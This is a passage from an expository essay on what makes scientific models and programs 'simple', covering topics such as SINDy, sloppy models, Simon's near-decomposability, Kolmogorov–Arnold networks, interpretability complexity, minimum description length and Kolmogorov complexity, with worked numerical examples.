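Another approach is to list possible terms in advance and look for the few that matter. *Discovering governing equations from data* (Brunton, Proctor and Kutz, 2015) introduced one such method, SINDy, short for "sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics". It looks for equations that give the rate at which something changes and assumes that only a few terms control that rate.

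Take a shuttlecock falling through the air, with measurements of its speed v in metres per second at many moments. SINDy first needs the acceleration at each moment, which the user can estimate from successive speeds. The user then chooses a library of candidate terms, say 1, v, v² and v³, and computes each of them at every moment. An ordinary least-squares fit might give

acceleration = 9.74 + 0.06v − 0.24v² + 0.002v³

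Next, SINDy sets every coefficient smaller than some cutoff to zero. With a cutoff of 0.1, the terms in v and v³ disappear. SINDy then refits the remaining terms, which might give 9.80 − 0.22v², and repeats the two steps until no more terms drop out. The result is gravity minus air resistance that grows with the square of the speed.

The user chooses the cutoff by testing the equations on data held back from the fit and plotting accuracy against the number of terms. This curve often has an "elbow", beyond which extra terms barely improve accuracy. The size of a coefficient also depends on the units. If the speeds were in centimetres per second, the coefficient of v² would be only 0.0022, and the same cutoff would delete the air resistance term, so users need to put the terms on a common scale first.

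Brunton and colleagues tested SINDy on the Lorenz equations, a chaotic system with three variables. A library of all products of up to two variables has ten terms for each equation, which makes 30 possible coefficients, and only seven of them should be non-zero. The method recovered the equations even from noisy data. It also found a model of the swirls that form in a fluid behind an obstacle, a model that had taken experts nearly 30 years to work out.

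SINDy is much faster than searching all possible trees, but it can only find terms that are in the library. It also measures length by counting terms, so a complicated function in the library counts as one term, however many nodes it has.

### Which formulas count as simple

The formula with fewer nodes is not always the one people find simpler. Kommenda, Beham and colleagues (2021), in *Complexity Measures for Multi-Objective Symbolic Regression*, give the example of e^(sin √x), which has four nodes, and 7x² + 3x + 5, which has nine if the whole sum counts as one operation. Most people would find the second formula simpler.

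One alternative is visitation length, which adds up the sizes of all the subtrees, so nodes deep inside a formula count several times. Kommenda and colleagues proposed another measure, which gives different symbols different weights. A constant scores 1 and a variable 2. Addition adds the scores of its parts, and multiplication adds 1 to each score before multiplying them. A square or square root squares the score of whatever is inside it, while a sine, exponential or logarithm raises 2 to the power of that score.

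| Measure | e^(sin √x) | 7x² + 3x + 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree length | 4 | 9 |
| Visitation length | 10 | 23 |
| Symbol-weighted | 65,536 | 17 |

These rules reproduce the symbol-weighted scores that Kommenda and colleagues report, but their printed definition cubes the score inside a square root, which would put the first formula even further ahead.

They compared these measures and a count of variables on nine problems, running the search 50 times for each combination of measure and problem and taking the most accurate formula from each front. The differences in accuracy were mostly small. The symbol-weighted measure did best on a problem whose answer is a plain sum of products, with an average error on new data of 0.30, compared with 0.56 for tree length. Always predicting the average would give an error of 1. But on a problem with a complicated answer, the symbol-weighted measure's average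 error was 5.5, compared with 0.05 for tree length, probably because the penalty kept the search away from the necessary functions.

The symbol-weighted measure also produced longer formulas, averaging 47 to 86 nodes depending on the problem, compared with 21 to 61 for tree length. Visitation length gave much the same results as tree length. The experiment did not test the formulas on readers, and the weights came from the researchers' own intuitions, so it does not show which measure best matches what people find readable.

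De Franca and colleagues analysed a competition that scored simplicity by the logarithm of the number of nodes in each formula, after software had tidied it up. They concede that size misses some constructions that are hard to read. The chain f(g(h(x))) has four nodes and the sum f(x) + h(x)·g(x) has eight, but the sum can be easier to think about because a reader can study each function separately. Visitation length also rates the chain as simpler, giving it 10 and the sum 22. The symbol-weighted measure rates the sum as simpler. If all three functions are sines, it gives the sum 29 and the chain 65,536.

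A formula can also be longer than it needs to be. In the same competition, one program's formula was correct except that it had 0.19 and 0.21 in two places where the true formula has 0.2. Because the two numbers differed, the software could not combine the parts around them, so a fairly short formula looked long and complicated.

### When most parameters hardly matter

Physicists also call a model simple when it has many parameters but only a few combinations of them affect what anyone can observe. Transtrum and colleagues call models like this "sloppy". A standard example is the sum of two decaying exponentials, which could describe the radiation from a mixture of two radioactive substances:

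y(t) = e^(−θ₁t) + e^(−θ₂t)

The parameters θ₁ and θ₂ are the two decay rates. Suppose the true rates are 1.0 and 1.2 and somebody measures y at times 1, 2 and 3. The first row below gives the true values, and the other two change the rates by about the same total amount:

| Rates | y(1) | y(2) | y(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.2 | 0.669 | 0.226 | 0.077 |
| 1.09 and 1.09 | 0.672 | 0.226 | 0.076 |
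| 1.1 and 1.3 | 0.605 | 0.185 | 0.057 |

Raising both decay rates changes the predictions a lot, but raising one and lowering the other hardly changes them, because the faster decay of one part makes up for the slower decay of the other.

The *Fisher information matrix* makes this precise. If each measurement has a random error of standard deviation σ, the entry for parameters i and j is

gᵢⱼ = (1/σ²) Σ (∂y/∂θᵢ)(∂y/∂θⱼ)

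where the sum runs over the measurements and each derivative is the sensitivity of the prediction to one parameter. With σ = 0.01, the matrix for the two exponentials has 2,309 and 1,304 on its diagonal and 1,722 in the other two places. Its eigenvalues, which measure the sensitivity to particular combinations of the parameters, are about 3,600 and 13.

The large eigenvalue belongs to 0.8θ₁ + 0.6θ₂, which is roughly an average of the rates. The small one belongs to 0.6θ₁ − 0.8θ₂, which is roughly their difference. The standard error of each combination is one over the square root of its eigenvalue. The measurements therefore fix the first combination to within about 0.017, but the second only to within about 0.28. Since the rates differ by 0.2, the experimenter cannot tell whether there are two rates or one. Physicists call the first combination "stiff" and the second "sloppy".

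The range of eigenvalues gets much wider with more parameters. *Comparing analytic and data-driven approaches to parameter identifiability* (2024) reports that in sloppy models with about ten parameters, the largest eigenvalue is commonly more than a million times the smallest. The eigenvalues typically fall by a roughly constant factor from one to the next, so no clear line separates the parameters that matter from those that don't.

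*Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) shows how this pattern can arise. It models particles that hop along a row of sites, with seven parameters for the chances of staying put or moving up to three sites either way. After one step, an observer who counts the particles at each site can measure all seven parameters equally well. After many steps, the particles have spread into a smooth hump, and only three combinations of the parameters still matter much: how fast the number of particles changes, how fast they drift and how fast they spread. Those are the three terms of the diffusion equation, which physicists used long before anyone could observe the individual hops.

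They found the same thing in the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down, with 13 parameters for an outside magnetic field and the influence of neighbouring magnets on one another. The model becomes sloppy in this way only when the observer can't see every magnet. As the observer sees fewer magnets, two combinations of parameters stay important and the rest matter less. These two are how far the temperature is from the point at which the material becomes magnetic, and the strength of the outside field.

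A simpler model is often a limiting case of a sloppy one. Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, describe a method that changes the parameters along the sloppiest combination until one or more reach a limit, such as zero or infinity, and then removes what no longer matters. With the two exponentials, one limit makes the rates equal and another makes one rate infinite, so that its term vanishes. Both limits leave one parameter. They point out that older physical theories are related to newer ones in the same way. Letting the speed of light go to infinity turns special relativity into Newton's mechanics, which has one constant fewer.

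A sloppy combination of parameters can hardly do harm by fitting noise, and the same is true of the directions that add almost nothing to Wilson's effective dimensionality. Quinn and colleagues conclude that one may still prefer the smaller model because it is easier to understand, but not because the larger one would overfit.

Like effective dimensionality, the eigenvalues depend on how the parameters are written, even on the units of a rate. To avoid this problem, Transtrum and colleagues also measure how far the predictions can move in each direction, which does not depend on units. They find the same hierarchy.

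It is less clear why so many models are sloppy. Quinn and colleagues review a proof for models that predict smooth curves. Once a few points on such a curve are known, the rest of it can vary only slightly, so additional parameters have little effect. But the proof does not cover every model in which researchers have found sloppiness, and *Why the Swing Parameters Are Sloppy* (2026), a study of electricity generators, objects that the geometry alone does not explain why sloppiness should hold or when it should fail. *Scarce Data, Noisy Inferences, and Overfitting* (2025) finds sloppiness in a standard model of interacting species. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) traces sloppiness in those networks partly to the data, in which a few patterns account for most of the variation.

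A sloppy model can still have very long equations, so the two physical senses of simplicity are separate. Guidetti, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) combine them in *From Overparameterised Expressions to Parsimonious Models*, using the Fisher matrix to shorten formulas from symbolic regression. They found that deleting only the parts that the predictions are insensitive to is not enough. If a formula multiplies everything by 1.003, its predictions are very sensitive to that number, but the multiplication can be removed if the data are equally consistent with exactly 1. Their method therefore also checks how far each parameter is from a value that would simplify the formula, relative to the parameter's uncertainty. It then refits the shorter formula and keeps it only if it predicts held-back data about as well. In their tests, this made formulas much shorter and often more accurate on new data.

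### Whether elegance is a guide to truth

None of this shows that nature prefers short equations. 4gravitons' *Machine Learning, Occam's Razor, and Fundamental Physics*, a blog post by a physicist, argues that every idea of simplicity in fundamental physics is a matter of taste. Biologists and chemists can look for models with fewer organisms or reactions, but fundamental physicists build their theories directly from mathematics, so they can only prefer a theory that looks nice when written down or resembles theories they already know.

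Physicists often think of a theory as a basic version plus a series of smaller and smaller corrections, so it is natural to call the theory with the fewest corrections the simplest. This can mislead them. By that count, sin x = x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − … is infinitely complicated, though it has only two nodes as an expression tree. If the true theory of particles is like this, physicists who insist on as few corrections as possible will reject it. 4gravitons therefore only partly agrees with the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who invokes something like Occam's razor against theories that add new particles the data don't require, because it is not obvious which theory the razor favours.

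Elegance has caused trouble in other sciences too. Boge and colleagues summarise the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta's account of reflex theory, which tried to explain all behaviour as combinations of simple reflexes. Admirers compared it to Newton's laws. Its supporters maintained the theory by using vague terms and neglecting evidence that the same stimulus does not reliably produce the same response.

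Defenders of elegance can cite Planck's law of radiation, which began as a short formula fitted to data and led to quantum mechanics. But people are less likely to remember elegant formulas that failed, such as Galileo's circular orbits. The philosopher Mousa Mohammadian argues instead that simplicity is one of the aims of physics in its own right. That would be reason enough to look for simple theories, but physicists would still need a reason to believe them.

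Preferring short formulas does little harm when it only affects which formula to try first and the result is easy to check. Anyone who doubts T = 2.01√L can time another pendulum. The danger is greater in particle physics, where a test may need a new collider and physicists may have to rely on elegance as a guide for decades.

Sloppiness offers a better defence, at least for much of physics. Transtrum and colleagues suggest that the world is understandable because simple theories of large-scale behaviour are hidden inside complicated small-scale processes. On this view, the diffusion equation is short because most details of the hopping don't affect anything an observer can measure, not because of anyone's taste. The particle physicist Gian Giudice expects almost the opposite. Boge and colleagues quote him as writing that physicists uncover simpler laws as they move to smaller distances.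 In the hopping and Ising models, the simple description appears only at larger scales. The most fundamental laws, if there are any, don't arise from smaller-scale details that could stop mattering, so sloppiness gives no reason to expect those laws to be short.

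## Simple parts as the measure in computer science

When computer scientists call a large system simple, they usually mean that it consists of small parts with few connections, not that a very short program could do the same job. Many useful systems cannot be summed up in a short equation. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on most servers and phones, has tens of millions of lines of code. Yet thousands of programmers change it every year, because hardly any of them has to understand all of it. Someone who repairs the code for one brand of keyboard needs to know only that code and the few other parts it interacts with.

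### Parts that interact weakly

In a program of a million lines, any line could in principle affect any other, which gives about 500 billion pairs to check. If the program consists of 20,000 functions of 50 lines each, and each function uses five others, there are only 100,000 connections. To understand one function, a programmer reads its 50 lines and a short description of each of the five functions it uses. That takes the same effort whether the whole program has 10,000 lines or a million.

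The classic account of why this works is Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Simon, an economist and computer scientist, called a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions between its parts are weak, but not negligible, compared with the interactions inside each part.

*The Architecture of Complexity* describes a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Well-insulated walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Heat passes between neighbouring cubicles in the same room 50 to 100 times as easily as between cubicles in different rooms. If the cubicles all start at different temperatures, those in the same room will be about equally warm after a few hours, while the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building will be at one temperature.

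Over a few hours, one can predict what happens in a room while ignoring the others. Over a few days, the other rooms matter, but only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough.

Programmers create this situation on purpose with interfaces. An interface specifies what a part of a program accepts and returns, but not how it works, and the other parts may rely on nothing else. The stepping function in the pendulum simulation also works for a spring because it relies only on the acceleration it receives, not on how another function calculates it. Like the single thermometer, the interface passes on the one number that the rest of the program needs.

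How a programmer divides a program into parts affects how easy it is to change. In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas compared two ways of dividing a small program that indexes lines of text by every word in them. One version had a part for each step of the work, such as reading, rearranging and sorting. Every part relied on how the lines were stored, so a change in the storage meant changing them all. The other version gave the storage its own part, so only that part had to change.

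Simon also used a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, to explain why complex systems, including living things, so often have parts within parts. Both build watches of 1,000 pieces, and phone calls keep interrupting them. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls apart at every interruption. Hora builds stable units of ten pieces, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. If each piece carries a one per cent chance of interruption, Tempus finishes only about one attempt in 23,000. Simon estimated that Tempus needs 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. The correct figure is about 2,000, which still supports his argument. Simon counted five pieces' work for each of Hora's units, but a finished unit takes ten.

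A programmer who tests each function before building on it works like Hora. Separate tests help even more when somebody is searching for the right combination of parts. A thief who has to guess all the settings at once on a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can set them one at a time in about 500 attempts.

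Simon conceded that people might understand the world because so much of it is nearly decomposable, or might only see it that way because they fail to notice the parts that are not. The philosopher Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's paper, called the assumption of near-decomposability "a little optimistic" because, he argued, the connections that cut across a hierarchy are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict in any general way. Software has such connections too. If any function can change a shared variable, a mistake in one function can cause a failure in another that has no visible link to it.

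### Functions built from small functions

*A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact definition of a related idea, *compositional sparsity*. A function of d inputs is compositionally sparse if it can be built from functions that each depend on at most c variables, where c is a small constant, and the number of these functions grows no faster than some fixed power of d.

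A knockout tournament with eight players has this kind of structure. The winner depends on all eight players, but each of the seven matches depends on only two. As a formula, it is

f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈)))

Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, calculated how many units a neural network needs to approximate a function like this. A shallow network has one layer of units between the inputs and the output, while a deep network has several. Let n be the number of inputs, ε the largest acceptable error, and m the smoothness of the functions, meaning how many times one can differentiate them and still get something continuous. Leaving out constant factors, the numbers of units are

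shallow network: ε^(−n/m)

deep network with the same tree structure: (n − 1)ε^(−2/m)

For eight inputs, a smoothness of 2 and an error of 0.1, the shallow network needs 0.1⁻⁴ = 10,000 units, while the deep one needs 7 × 0.1⁻¹ = 70.

Measuring the function on a grid can show where these numbers come from. With a smoothness of 2, an error of 0.1 requires a spacing of about √0.1, or about 3.16 points along each input. A grid over eight inputs then has 3.16⁸ = 10,000 points. A grid over two inputs has only ten, and the tree has seven functions of two inputs, for a total of 70 points. With 16 inputs, the shallow network would need 100 million units and the deep one 150.

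The deep network also has far fewer parameters. Each of its units has four, for a total of 280, while each unit of the shallow network has ten, for a total of 100,000. The deep network is therefore simpler by the statistician's criterion as well as the computer scientist's.

These figures show how fast the networks grow, not their actual sizes, because the missing constants could be large. The shallow figure is also for the hardest functions of eight inputs with that smoothness. Some functions with a tree structure, such as the sum of the eight inputs, are easy for a shallow network, but it has no general way to take advantage of the tree. A deep network can take advantage of it as long as the network's structure contains the tree, even if the two don't match exactly.

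Danhofer and colleagues prove that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is compositionally sparse. In outline, their proof translates any efficient calculation into a circuit of logic gates. Each gate has only a few inputs, and the number of gates grows only as a power of the number of inputs to the circuit. Deep networks of manageable size can therefore represent practically anything that is feasible to compute, which may partly explain why they work on so many problems.

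However, compositional sparsity is far too weak a test of whether people can understand a function. An encryption program also consists of small steps that each involve a few bits, but its designers chose those steps so that nobody could see any pattern in the output.

A learning algorithm may not be able to find the parts either. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, which assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as modern cryptography requires. Under that assumption, no efficient algorithm can use examples of inputs and outputs alone to learn every function that has a small circuit. Learning becomes much easier when the examples also include intermediate results, such as the score of every match in the tournament and not just the name of the champion.

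### Networks with curves on their connections

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks are an attempt to build a neural network from parts that people can inspect one by one. In an ordinary network, each connection multiplies a number by a weight, and each unit adds up what it receives and applies a fixed function. In *KAN*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) put a learnable curve on each connection instead, and their units only add. Since each curve has one input and one output, the user can plot it and, if it looks like a sine or a parabola, replace it with the formula.

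The name refers to a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s. It states that one can build any continuous function of several variables, over a bounded range, from addition and functions of one variable:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q(Σ_p φ_qp(x_p))

Here p runs over the n inputs and q runs from 1 to 2n + 1, so a function of two variables needs ten inner curves and five outer ones. Under the theorem, the curves need not be smooth, and some are too jagged to learn in practice. Liu and colleagues therefore allow more layers than the theorem uses, expecting that most functions in science are smooth and have small parts.

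One of their networks learned to divide positive numbers. It began with five units in the middle layer, and after the researchers had removed those that contributed little, one unit and three curves remained. The curves were two logarithms and an exponential, which compute

x/y = e^(log x − log y)

To divide 6 by 2, the network takes the logarithms 1.79 and 0.69, subtracts them to get 1.10, and applies the exponential to get 3. Slide rules use the same principle, but few people would write a fraction that way. The expression tree for exp(ln x − ln y) has six nodes, while the tree for x/y has three. The network needed the longer expression because its units could add but not divide.

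Multiplication gave a similar result. One network that learned xy used the identity 2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²). In the follow-up paper *KAN 2.0* (2024), another network trained on the same task used xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, which the paper calls "far from obvious". *KAN 2.0* addresses this by adding units that multiply. The network then needed only one such unit, and all the curves became straight lines. Whether the parts look natural therefore depends partly on which primitives the designer supplies.

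An unfamiliar decomposition can also be the better one. In relativity, two speeds u and v, measured as fractions of the speed of light, combine to (u + v)/(1 + uv). When Liu and colleagues built a network for this formula by hand, they needed five layers, but training produced a network with two. Two are enough because the formula equals tanh(artanh u + artanh v). Physicists call artanh u the rapidity, and rapidities add. Two speeds of 0.5 each have a rapidity of 0.55, and the sum, 1.10, converts back to a speed of 0.8. Somebody who had never heard of rapidity might have discovered it from the network. But Liu and colleagues also warn that trained networks can be hard to interpret because they do a calculation with fewer parts than people are comfortable with.

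Even when a person can read every curve, the complete formula may be too complicated to understand. Liu and colleagues tested their method by predicting a knot's signature, which is a whole number, from geometric measurements of the knot. Earlier researchers working with Google DeepMind had found a simple fraction, λμᵣ/(μᵣ² + μᵢ²), that gives the right signature for 83.1 per cent of the test cases. A formula extracted from a Kolmogorov–Arnold network reached 84.0 per cent, but it has more than 20 fitted numbers and puts a sine and a tangent inside an exponential.

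The curves may also match no familiar function. In *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Bagrow and Bongard (2026) trained a standard Kolmogorov–Arnold network with a multiplying unit on sin(x)/x. The network learned curves that together gave accurate predictions but had no recognisable form, although it could have learned sin x on one connection and 1/x on another. Bagrow and Bongard call this decomposition pathological.

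If we multiply sin x by any function g(x) that is never zero and divide 1/x by the same function, the product is still sin(x)/x. All these pairs give the same prediction error, so training the network to reduce that error does not favor sin x and 1/x over the others.

Bagrow and Bongard measure *symbolic fidelity*, the share of active connections whose curves closely match a short formula built from a given list of functions. The standard network scored 0 per cent. They then trained a network in which each connection can combine familiar functions with a free curve, using a BIC-style penalty on the number of terms, and it scored 100 per cent.

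The improvement can reduce accuracy. On ten test formulas with three network layouts each, the modified network's typical symbolic fidelity was never lower than the standard network's and was often much higher. But the modified network met a strict accuracy target in only 23 of the 30 cases, compared with 29 for the standard network.

### The cost of answering questions

Computer scientists also compare models by how much computation it takes to answer questions about them. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) considers questions about why a model classified a particular case as it did. It calls one class of models more interpretable than another if such questions are computationally easier to answer for the first class.

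Suppose a bank gives loan applicants 5 points for a steady job, 4 for savings, 2 for owning a home and 1 for an old account, and approves anyone with at least 6 points. For an applicant who has all four, the smallest set of facts that guarantees approval, whatever the others are, contains two facts. No single fact is enough, but the job and the savings make 9 points. One can find such a set by sorting the points and adding them up from the largest until they reach the threshold, and this method also works for a linear model with thousands of inputs.

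Counting how many of the possible applicants the bank would approve is harder. Four facts give 16 combinations, and checking them all shows that nine pass. With 100 facts there are more than 10³⁰ combinations, and nobody knows a fast exact method that works for every linear model.

Decision trees have the opposite strengths. Counting the combinations that lead to approval is easy, because a branch with d tests covers 2^(n−d) of the 2ⁿ combinations, and we can add up the branches that end in approval. But finding the smallest set of facts that guarantees a decision is hard. For neural networks, both tasks are hard, and so is just checking whether a given set of facts guarantees the decision.

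Barceló and colleagues conclude that linear models and trees are both more interpretable than neural networks, but that neither is clearly more interpretable than the other. This conclusion depends on the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, roughly that solving some problems is much harder than checking their solutions. A finer analysis suggests that shallow networks are more interpretable than deep ones, so although depth can make a network much smaller, it can also make questions about it harder to answer.

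Later work complicates this ranking. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) compares questions about single decisions with questions about a model's behaviour as a whole. Finding a small set of inputs that settles the answer in every case is harder than finding one that settles a single case in linear models, but easier in trees and neural networks. *Hard to Explain* (2024) shows that the difficulty also depends on which inputs count as realistic. According to *Additive Models Explained* (2025), even questions about generalised additive models, which people can read one curve at a time, can be easy or hard to answer, depending on the type of input and on whether the model predicts a number or a class.

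The most important result on simple parts concerns ensembles, which combine the predictions of many models. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) proves that explaining an ensemble's decisions can remain intractable even when every model in it is tiny. Suppose each of several hundred trees uses three yes-or-no inputs and votes to reject exactly one combination of their values, and the ensemble accepts a case only if every tree votes for it. Each tree is easy to understand, and if no two trees shared an input, it would also be easy to tell whether the ensemble accepts any case at all. When trees share inputs, answering that question means solving the satisfiability problem, for which no fast general method is known.

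This criterion has the advantage of allowing proofs, but it measures a computer's work rather than a person's. Because it is based on how that work grows with the size of the model, a tree with a million branches still counts as interpretable for any question that a computer can answer by going through the branches. The proofs also concern the worst case in each class, and it may be much easier to answer questions about a particular neural network than about the worst one.

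### Many ways to divide the same function

The main objection to judging a model by its parts is that the same function can be built from different parts. Two networks that learned the product xy used different identities, and a third used a multiplying unit. Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Symbolic—KAN* that the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem guarantees that suitable curves exist, but not that they are unique. Danhofer and colleagues list it as an open question which of the many possible decompositions a network will learn, and whether its design, the training method or the data determines this.

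This matters to a scientist who wants to learn from the parts. In *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) found that small changes in the random starting values or the settings often led to different formulas from the same data. They blame the usual way of turning curves into formulas, which treats each curve separately. Over a limited range, a stretched sine can look almost exactly like a parabola, so a tiny difference in the curve can change which formula fits best. A wrong choice also distorts the input to later layers.

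They instead try each candidate inside the network, briefly retrain the whole network and keep the candidate with the smallest overall error. In their tests this reduced the typical error by up to 99.8 per cent and gave more consistent formulas. But the parts of a consistent formula need not correspond to anything in nature, since a method could return the same odd identity for xy every time.

Dividing a model into smaller parts also creates more connections to follow. A programmer can read a 100-line function from top to bottom. If somebody splits it into 100 one-line functions, each part is as simple as it could be, but the reader has to remember 100 names and keep jumping between functions. Experiments on how programmers read code can help determine how finely to divide a program.

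The same problem grows quickly in networks. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network with ten inputs, two layers of ten units and one output has 210 curves, which a patient person could plot and inspect. But it has 1,000 routes from an input to the output, and another layer of ten units would add 100 curves and multiply the routes by ten. Faroughi and colleagues say that a deep network of this kind, written out as a formula, can be as opaque as an ordinary one. Bagrow and Bongard make the same point about networks with perfect symbolic fidelity, and leave open when interpretable components produce an interpretable model.

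Simon's account suggests part of an answer. The building was easy to understand because little heat passed between the rooms, and it would have been just as easy if each room had been complicated inside. Putting a readable curve on every connection makes the parts simple but does not weaken the interactions between them. Removing connections helps, but the parts that then interact weakly may not be the units or layers the designer chose. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) therefore look for ways to regroup a trained network into simpler parts without changing what it computes.

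## Description length as a common measure, and its dependence on the language

One formula may have an extra parameter while another has three extra symbols. Neither count is enough to decide which formula is simpler, and neither reflects the simplicity gained by reusing a part. The main attempt to put parameters, symbols and reuse on one scale is the *minimum description length* principle, which measures everything in bits. The Finnish information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced it in 1978. Under this principle, the best model is the one that gives the shortest complete description of the data.

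### What the code charges for

Suppose somebody wants to send a pendulum's periods to a colleague who already knows the string lengths. They could send every period in full, or they could send a formula followed by the small corrections that turn its predictions into the actual timings. The length of the second message is

L(model) + L(data given model)

The first term covers the formula and its parameter values. The second covers the corrections, and it shrinks as the data become more probable under the model. The shortest message usually comes from a formula of intermediate complexity, because a crude formula needs long corrections and an elaborate one takes long to describe.

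Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022) describe a code of this kind for formulas in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*. They use natural logarithms, so they measure description length in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

Each node of the expression tree adds ln n to the description length, where n is the number of different symbols in the formula, because the sender has to say which of the n symbols goes there. A formula's k nodes therefore add k ln n.

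Stating a parameter θ takes ln(|θ|/Δ) + ln 2 nats, where Δ is the step to which the sender rounds it and ln 2 encodes the sign. Smaller steps make the parameter longer to state, while larger ones make the fit worse. The best compromise is a step of about 3.5 standard errors, so a parameter takes longer to state if the data determine it precisely. With 100 times as many measurements, the standard errors are ten times smaller and each parameter takes ln 10, or about 2.3, more nats. Half the BIC penalty per parameter grows by the same amount.

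This code does not shorten repeated patterns, but a code that allows definitions does. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that a sender can store a recurring pattern once in the model instead of repeating it. If the same 20-symbol rule decides all seven matches in the knockout tournament with eight players, writing the tournament out as one formula takes more than 130 symbols. A program that states the rule once and then refers to it by name needs fewer than 40.

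### Two equations for the expanding universe

Most symbolic regression programs search partly at random, so they can miss a good formula. Bartlett and colleagues instead fit every formula of up to ten nodes built from a chosen set of symbols. With eight symbols (x, a parameter, the reciprocal, the four arithmetic operations and powers), there are 5.2 million such formulas, of which about 134,000 are distinct. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (Desmond, 2025) describes a test on 100,000 noiseless points from a bell curve. Of six programs, only the exhaustive search found the curve's formula in its simplest form. One other found it with unnecessary parameters, and four missed it.

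Bartlett and colleagues applied their search to 32 measurements of how fast the universe was expanding at different times. In their formulas, y is the square of the expansion rate, and x is the factor by which the universe has grown since the light set out. Standard cosmology gives the Friedmann equation, y = θ₀ + θ₁x³. The constant stands for dark energy, and the cube for matter, which was denser when the universe was smaller. The search preferred y = θ₀x². The costs in nats, leaving out a constant that is the same for every formula, were:

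| Cost | θ₀x² | θ₀ + θ₁x³ |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 8.36 | 7.28 |
| Symbols | 5.49 | 12.48 |
| Parameters | 2.53 | 3.76 |
| Total | 16.39 | 23.51 |

The code represents x² as x·x, so the first formula has five nodes and three different symbols, and encoding them takes 5 ln 3 = 5.49 nats. Its parameter is 3,883 with a standard error of about 180. The sender rounds it to steps of about 620, and stating the number of steps and the sign takes 2.53 nats.

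The Friedmann equation fits slightly better but ranks 39th. Desmond converts the difference of 7.12 nats into odds of 1,240 to 1 against it. The conversion is possible because this code is equivalent to a Bayesian comparison in which longer formulas start with a lower probability.

This is not a good reason to give up standard cosmology, because the measurements have errors of about 20 per cent and the code favours short formulas when data are poor. When Bartlett and colleagues generated artificial data from the Friedmann equation, they needed about 1,000 measurements at the present precision before the equation ranked first, but only ten with errors of five per cent or less.

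The odds also depend on the language, even when the data and the fit stay the same. Of the 7.12 nats, 6.99 come from encoding the symbols. If the language had a symbol for cubing, the Friedmann equation would need six nodes instead of nine, and the odds against it would fall from 1,240:1 to about 74:1. If the language had a single symbol F for the whole equation, written F(θ₀, θ₁, x), the equation's total would be 15.4 nats, less than the total for θ₀x².

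A fair code would include the length of the definition of F, the set of symbols. Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge that the sender has to tell the receiver this set in advance, and that their code leaves out the length of that message. But any definition of F also has to be written in some language.

### The shortest program

A programming language can express any definition that a computer can use, so it might seem to solve this problem. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of an object x, such as a string of bits, is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. A string that repeats 01 half a million times has very low complexity, and so do the first million binary digits of π, although they look random. For a record of a million coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the record.

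Kolmogorov complexity reflects compositional structure as well as length, because programs can define parts and reuse them. But no program can compute K(x) for every x, which *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (2011) notes is a major drawback. In practice, scientists can find short descriptions but usually can't prove that no shorter one exists.

The definition seems to depend on the programming language. The *invariance theorem* limits this dependence: for any two universal languages U and V, meaning languages in which one can write every possible program, there is a constant C such that

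|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ C

for every object x. The proof uses an interpreter, a program in one language that runs programs written in another. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of LISP and Python. Anyone who has a short Python program for x can turn it into a LISP program by attaching a Python interpreter written in LISP. This adds the length of the interpreter, which is the same whatever x is. The same trick works in the other direction, and C is the length of the longer interpreter.

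An interpreter of a few thousand bits is negligible next to an object of a billion bits, but it is much longer than a typical formula. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Andrey Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to agree to within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. Constantin, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Patterns in the Equations of Physics*, collected 852 formulas from a handbook of physics. They average 11 symbols, or about 34 bits in a code that gives common symbols short codewords. Even if Kolmogorov was right, two reasonable languages could therefore disagree about a formula by several times its length, so the invariance theorem can't determine which of two such formulas is simpler.

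It is also easy to build a language that favours any chosen object. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes adding a rule to an existing language so that one very short program outputs the chosen string. The new language is still universal, so the theorem still applies to it.

It is hard to exclude such artificial-looking languages on principle. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, the physicist Markus Müller tried to average over all universal computers, giving less weight to those that are hard for others to simulate. He proved that no consistent set of such weights exists for the set of all computers.

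### A language with one operator

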